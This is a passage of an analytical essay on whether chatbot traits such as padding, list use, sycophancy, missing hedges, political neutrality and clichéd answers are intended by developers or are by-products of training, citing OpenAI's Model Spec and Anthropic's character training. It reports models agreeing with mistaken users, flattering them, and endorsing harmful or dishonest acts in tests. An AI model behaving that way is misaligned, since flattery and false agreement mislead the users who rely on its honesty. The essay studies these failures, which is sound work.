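The protest shows that a developer who makes a model less agreeable may have to restore some of its earlier manner. It doesn't show that users wanted to hear false things, because they had other reasons to object. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, its automatic switching between faster and slower models malfunctioned at launch, and people had built habits and work around GPT-4o. OpenAI restored warmth to GPT-5, and a model can be warm without taking the user's side.

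The protesters may also have been a small minority. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, since most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. But OpenAI was evidently able to withdraw the model once it could offer something similar enough.

### Four tests

The three explanations lead to different expectations. If developers intended a trait, we would expect them to have asked for it somewhere. If training exaggerated it, models should show more of it than people prefer, and it should fade when developers correct the reward. If demand sustains it, it should tend to return after developers remove it. It also matters whether people would still endorse the trait on reflection, for example after learning that the flattering answer was wrong or that everyone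 else got the same joke.

| Trait | Have developers asked for it in writing? | Would people endorse it on reflection? | Do models show more than people prefer? | Does it return or persist without the known cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Thorough ones, but not padding | Probably not the padding | Yes | Not always |
| Lists and bold text | Yes, in moderation | Probably | Not clearly | Little evidence |
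| Agreement with mistaken users | No | Probably not, but untested | Probably | Often, through other causes |
| Leaving out "I think" when unsure | No | Probably not, but untested | Reward models favour it too strongly | Untested |
| Neutrality on politics | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Probably, because it is policy |
| Typical answers | No | For one answer, perhaps | Probably | Often |

It is hard to measure whether models give agreeable and typical answers more often than people prefer. The evidence that they do is that human ratings show only a modest preference for such answers, while some trained models give them most of the time.

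### Long answers and lists

OpenAI's Model Spec gives models conflicting reasons to write at length and to be brief. Both the 2024 and October 2025 versions call for "thorough and detailed responses" but warn against redundant text, which wastes users' time and costs developers money when they pay by the token. In 2025 OpenAI added that formatting should be used "judiciously" and that a simple factual question deserves a short answer. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the rejected answer begins by explaining that France is a country in Western Europe with a rich history.

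OpenAI wanted thorough answers, but padding is largely a by-product of training. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour padding that most people reject, and Singhal and colleagues could sometimes shorten answers by balancing the training labels.

Users still vote for longer answers when the answers also differ in other ways, which gives developers some reason to keep them long. There is stronger evidence that lists are intended, because OpenAI allows them and people chose structured answers about as often as reward models did.

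### Agreement

OpenAI's rule on sycophancy is fairly strict. In the October 2025 Spec, the company wants the model to be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", and it forbids even white lies. If a user who cheated on his partner asks whether she will forgive him, the model shouldn't tell him that she surely will.

OpenAI's examples are gentler than its rule. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables. The approved answer compliments it at length, suggests adding a sensory detail and calls departing from the pattern "perfectly fine". The rejected answer also praises the poem heavily but doesn't mention the pattern. OpenAI therefore prohibits leaving out a relevant fault but allows plenty of compliments. A rater who learned the standard from this example might still favour the kinder of two accurate answers.

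It's unclear how many people would endorse sycophancy on reflection. Cheng and colleagues' participants didn't seem to notice it, and people can't endorse a bias they haven't noticed. A better experiment would have people rate a conversation, show them how the chatbot treated the other person in the same quarrel, and ask them to rate the conversation again. Many people would probably change their ratings, since truthfulness was the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey.

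Models' tendency to agree is best explained as a by-product of training that users' approval makes hard to remove and easy to miss in testing. OpenAI didn't intend it, and training can produce it from a small bias in the ratings, or even without human ratings, as happened with Olmo. OpenAI did intend a supportive tone. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 revision, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

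### Hedging

OpenAI has asked for some kinds of hedging and discouraged others. Since 2024, it has suggested phrases such as "I think" and "It might be" for answers that have a decent chance of being wrong. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking alone doesn't settle when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected scores are

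confident answer: 4p
hedged answer: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
no answer: 2

Answering confidently scores best when p is above 50%, and not answering scores best below that, so the model would never need to hedge. If a confident mistake instead loses 4 points, a confident answer is worth 8p − 4, and hedging scores best when p is between 50% and 83%. The second set of point values better fits OpenAI's request for more explicit doubt when a mistake could do serious harm.

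Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to mark down even correct answers that express doubt. OpenAI's reward models aren't public, but if they share this bias, they work against OpenAI's written instructions. The lack of expressed doubt is therefore probably a by-product of training.

Political neutrality is the most clearly intended part of the style. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI approves "I don't have any opinions on that" as the start of an answer about affirmative action. On most moral questions, OpenAI wants the model to describe the main views without taking a side, but to state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Stray and colleagues' survey suggests that many users accept the policy.

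OpenAI doesn't want that neutrality everywhere. A model breaks the Spec if it replies "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. If a model surveys opinions on which laptop to buy, the developer may have intended balance only for harder questions, and training may have extended it too far. The boundary is unclear, though, because OpenAI approves of balance on an ordinary practical choice in the dog example.

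### Typical answers

In October 2025, OpenAI said it wanted creative work to involve some risk, "not always going for the safest or most predictable option". When considering names for a podcast about property in Las Vegas, it rejected "vegas living" as a cliché and approved a list that included "The House Always Wins".

But a model could follow this rule and still give every user the same clever name. Each example is about a single answer, and Guo and Wolfe's tests take only one answer from each model per prompt. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by almost 30 points on the part of the Spec that includes creativity, but that part also covers accuracy and other skills, and the gap would be no smaller if GPT-5 gave every user the same few ideas.

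Ratings also miss repetition across responses. A rater who sees "The House Always Wins" once may find it witty, and can't mark it down for having been given to a thousand other people. Each choice may be reasonable on reflection even though nobody would choose the overall result. This makes typicality the hardest trait to describe as something anyone wanted.

Customer demand probably does little to create or correct the agreeable, average style. Most users never see the answers other people get, so a company gains few customers by making its answers more varied.

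### A personality that developers write

Developers now shape some of a model's personality more directly than through ordinary ratings. Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 in 2024 and described it in *Claude's Character*. Anthropic writes a list of traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude generates messages relevant to a trait, writes several answers that express it, and ranks them by how well they fit the character. Anthropic then trains a preference model on these rankings. People choose the traits and check their effects, but no human rater compares the answers.

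In the same essay, Anthropic rejected three ways for Claude to handle users' differing views. It thought adopting the views of whoever Claude was talking to would be insincere, and pointed out that moderate views are still one particular set of views. It also argued that a model that claims to have no views appears less biased than it is. This is good evidence that at least one developer didn't want its model to have an agreeable or average personality.

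Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage reliance that doesn't serve the user. It also treats needless warnings and vague, overcautious answers as failures. On divisive political questions, though, it asks for the reticence that professionals usually show with the public. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both want a balanced default on politics, but they disagree about whether a model should claim to have no opinions.

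*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Either approach can change which answers are rated highly, for instance by marking down flattery that users would have liked. But character training still teaches a model to produce high-ranking answers, so it can exaggerate a small preference, just as training on human ratings does, and make even a deliberately written personality uniform. If Claude slightly favours thoughtful-sounding answers when it ranks them, the trained model may sound thoughtful all the time.

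It is uncertain whether this training has made Claude less sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Claude endorsed harmful or dishonest acts less often than GPT-5 did, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to character training.

### OpenAI retires its style rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and that a model's style should now adapt to what people prefer.

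Mowshowitz objects that some of what OpenAI removed from the Spec went beyond style. The earlier version had sections on curiosity and on loving humanity, which he would have given more weight. Otherwise, he considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI still discourages one kind of adaptation, in which the model says what it thinks people want to hear. Users can ask it to argue for a side, but it should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It wants GPT to consider how users might respond if they had more information or time to think, which is close to asking what they would endorse on reflection.

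The revision makes it harder to tell an intended style from a by-product. Under the older rules, a critic could show that a padded answer broke a written rule against padding. Now the standard for much of a model's style is what people prefer, and OpenAI has to infer that from requests, past conversations, ratings and clicks. These can conflict, as when a user asks for short answers but clicks thumbs-up on long ones, and OpenAI must then decide which counts as the user's preference.
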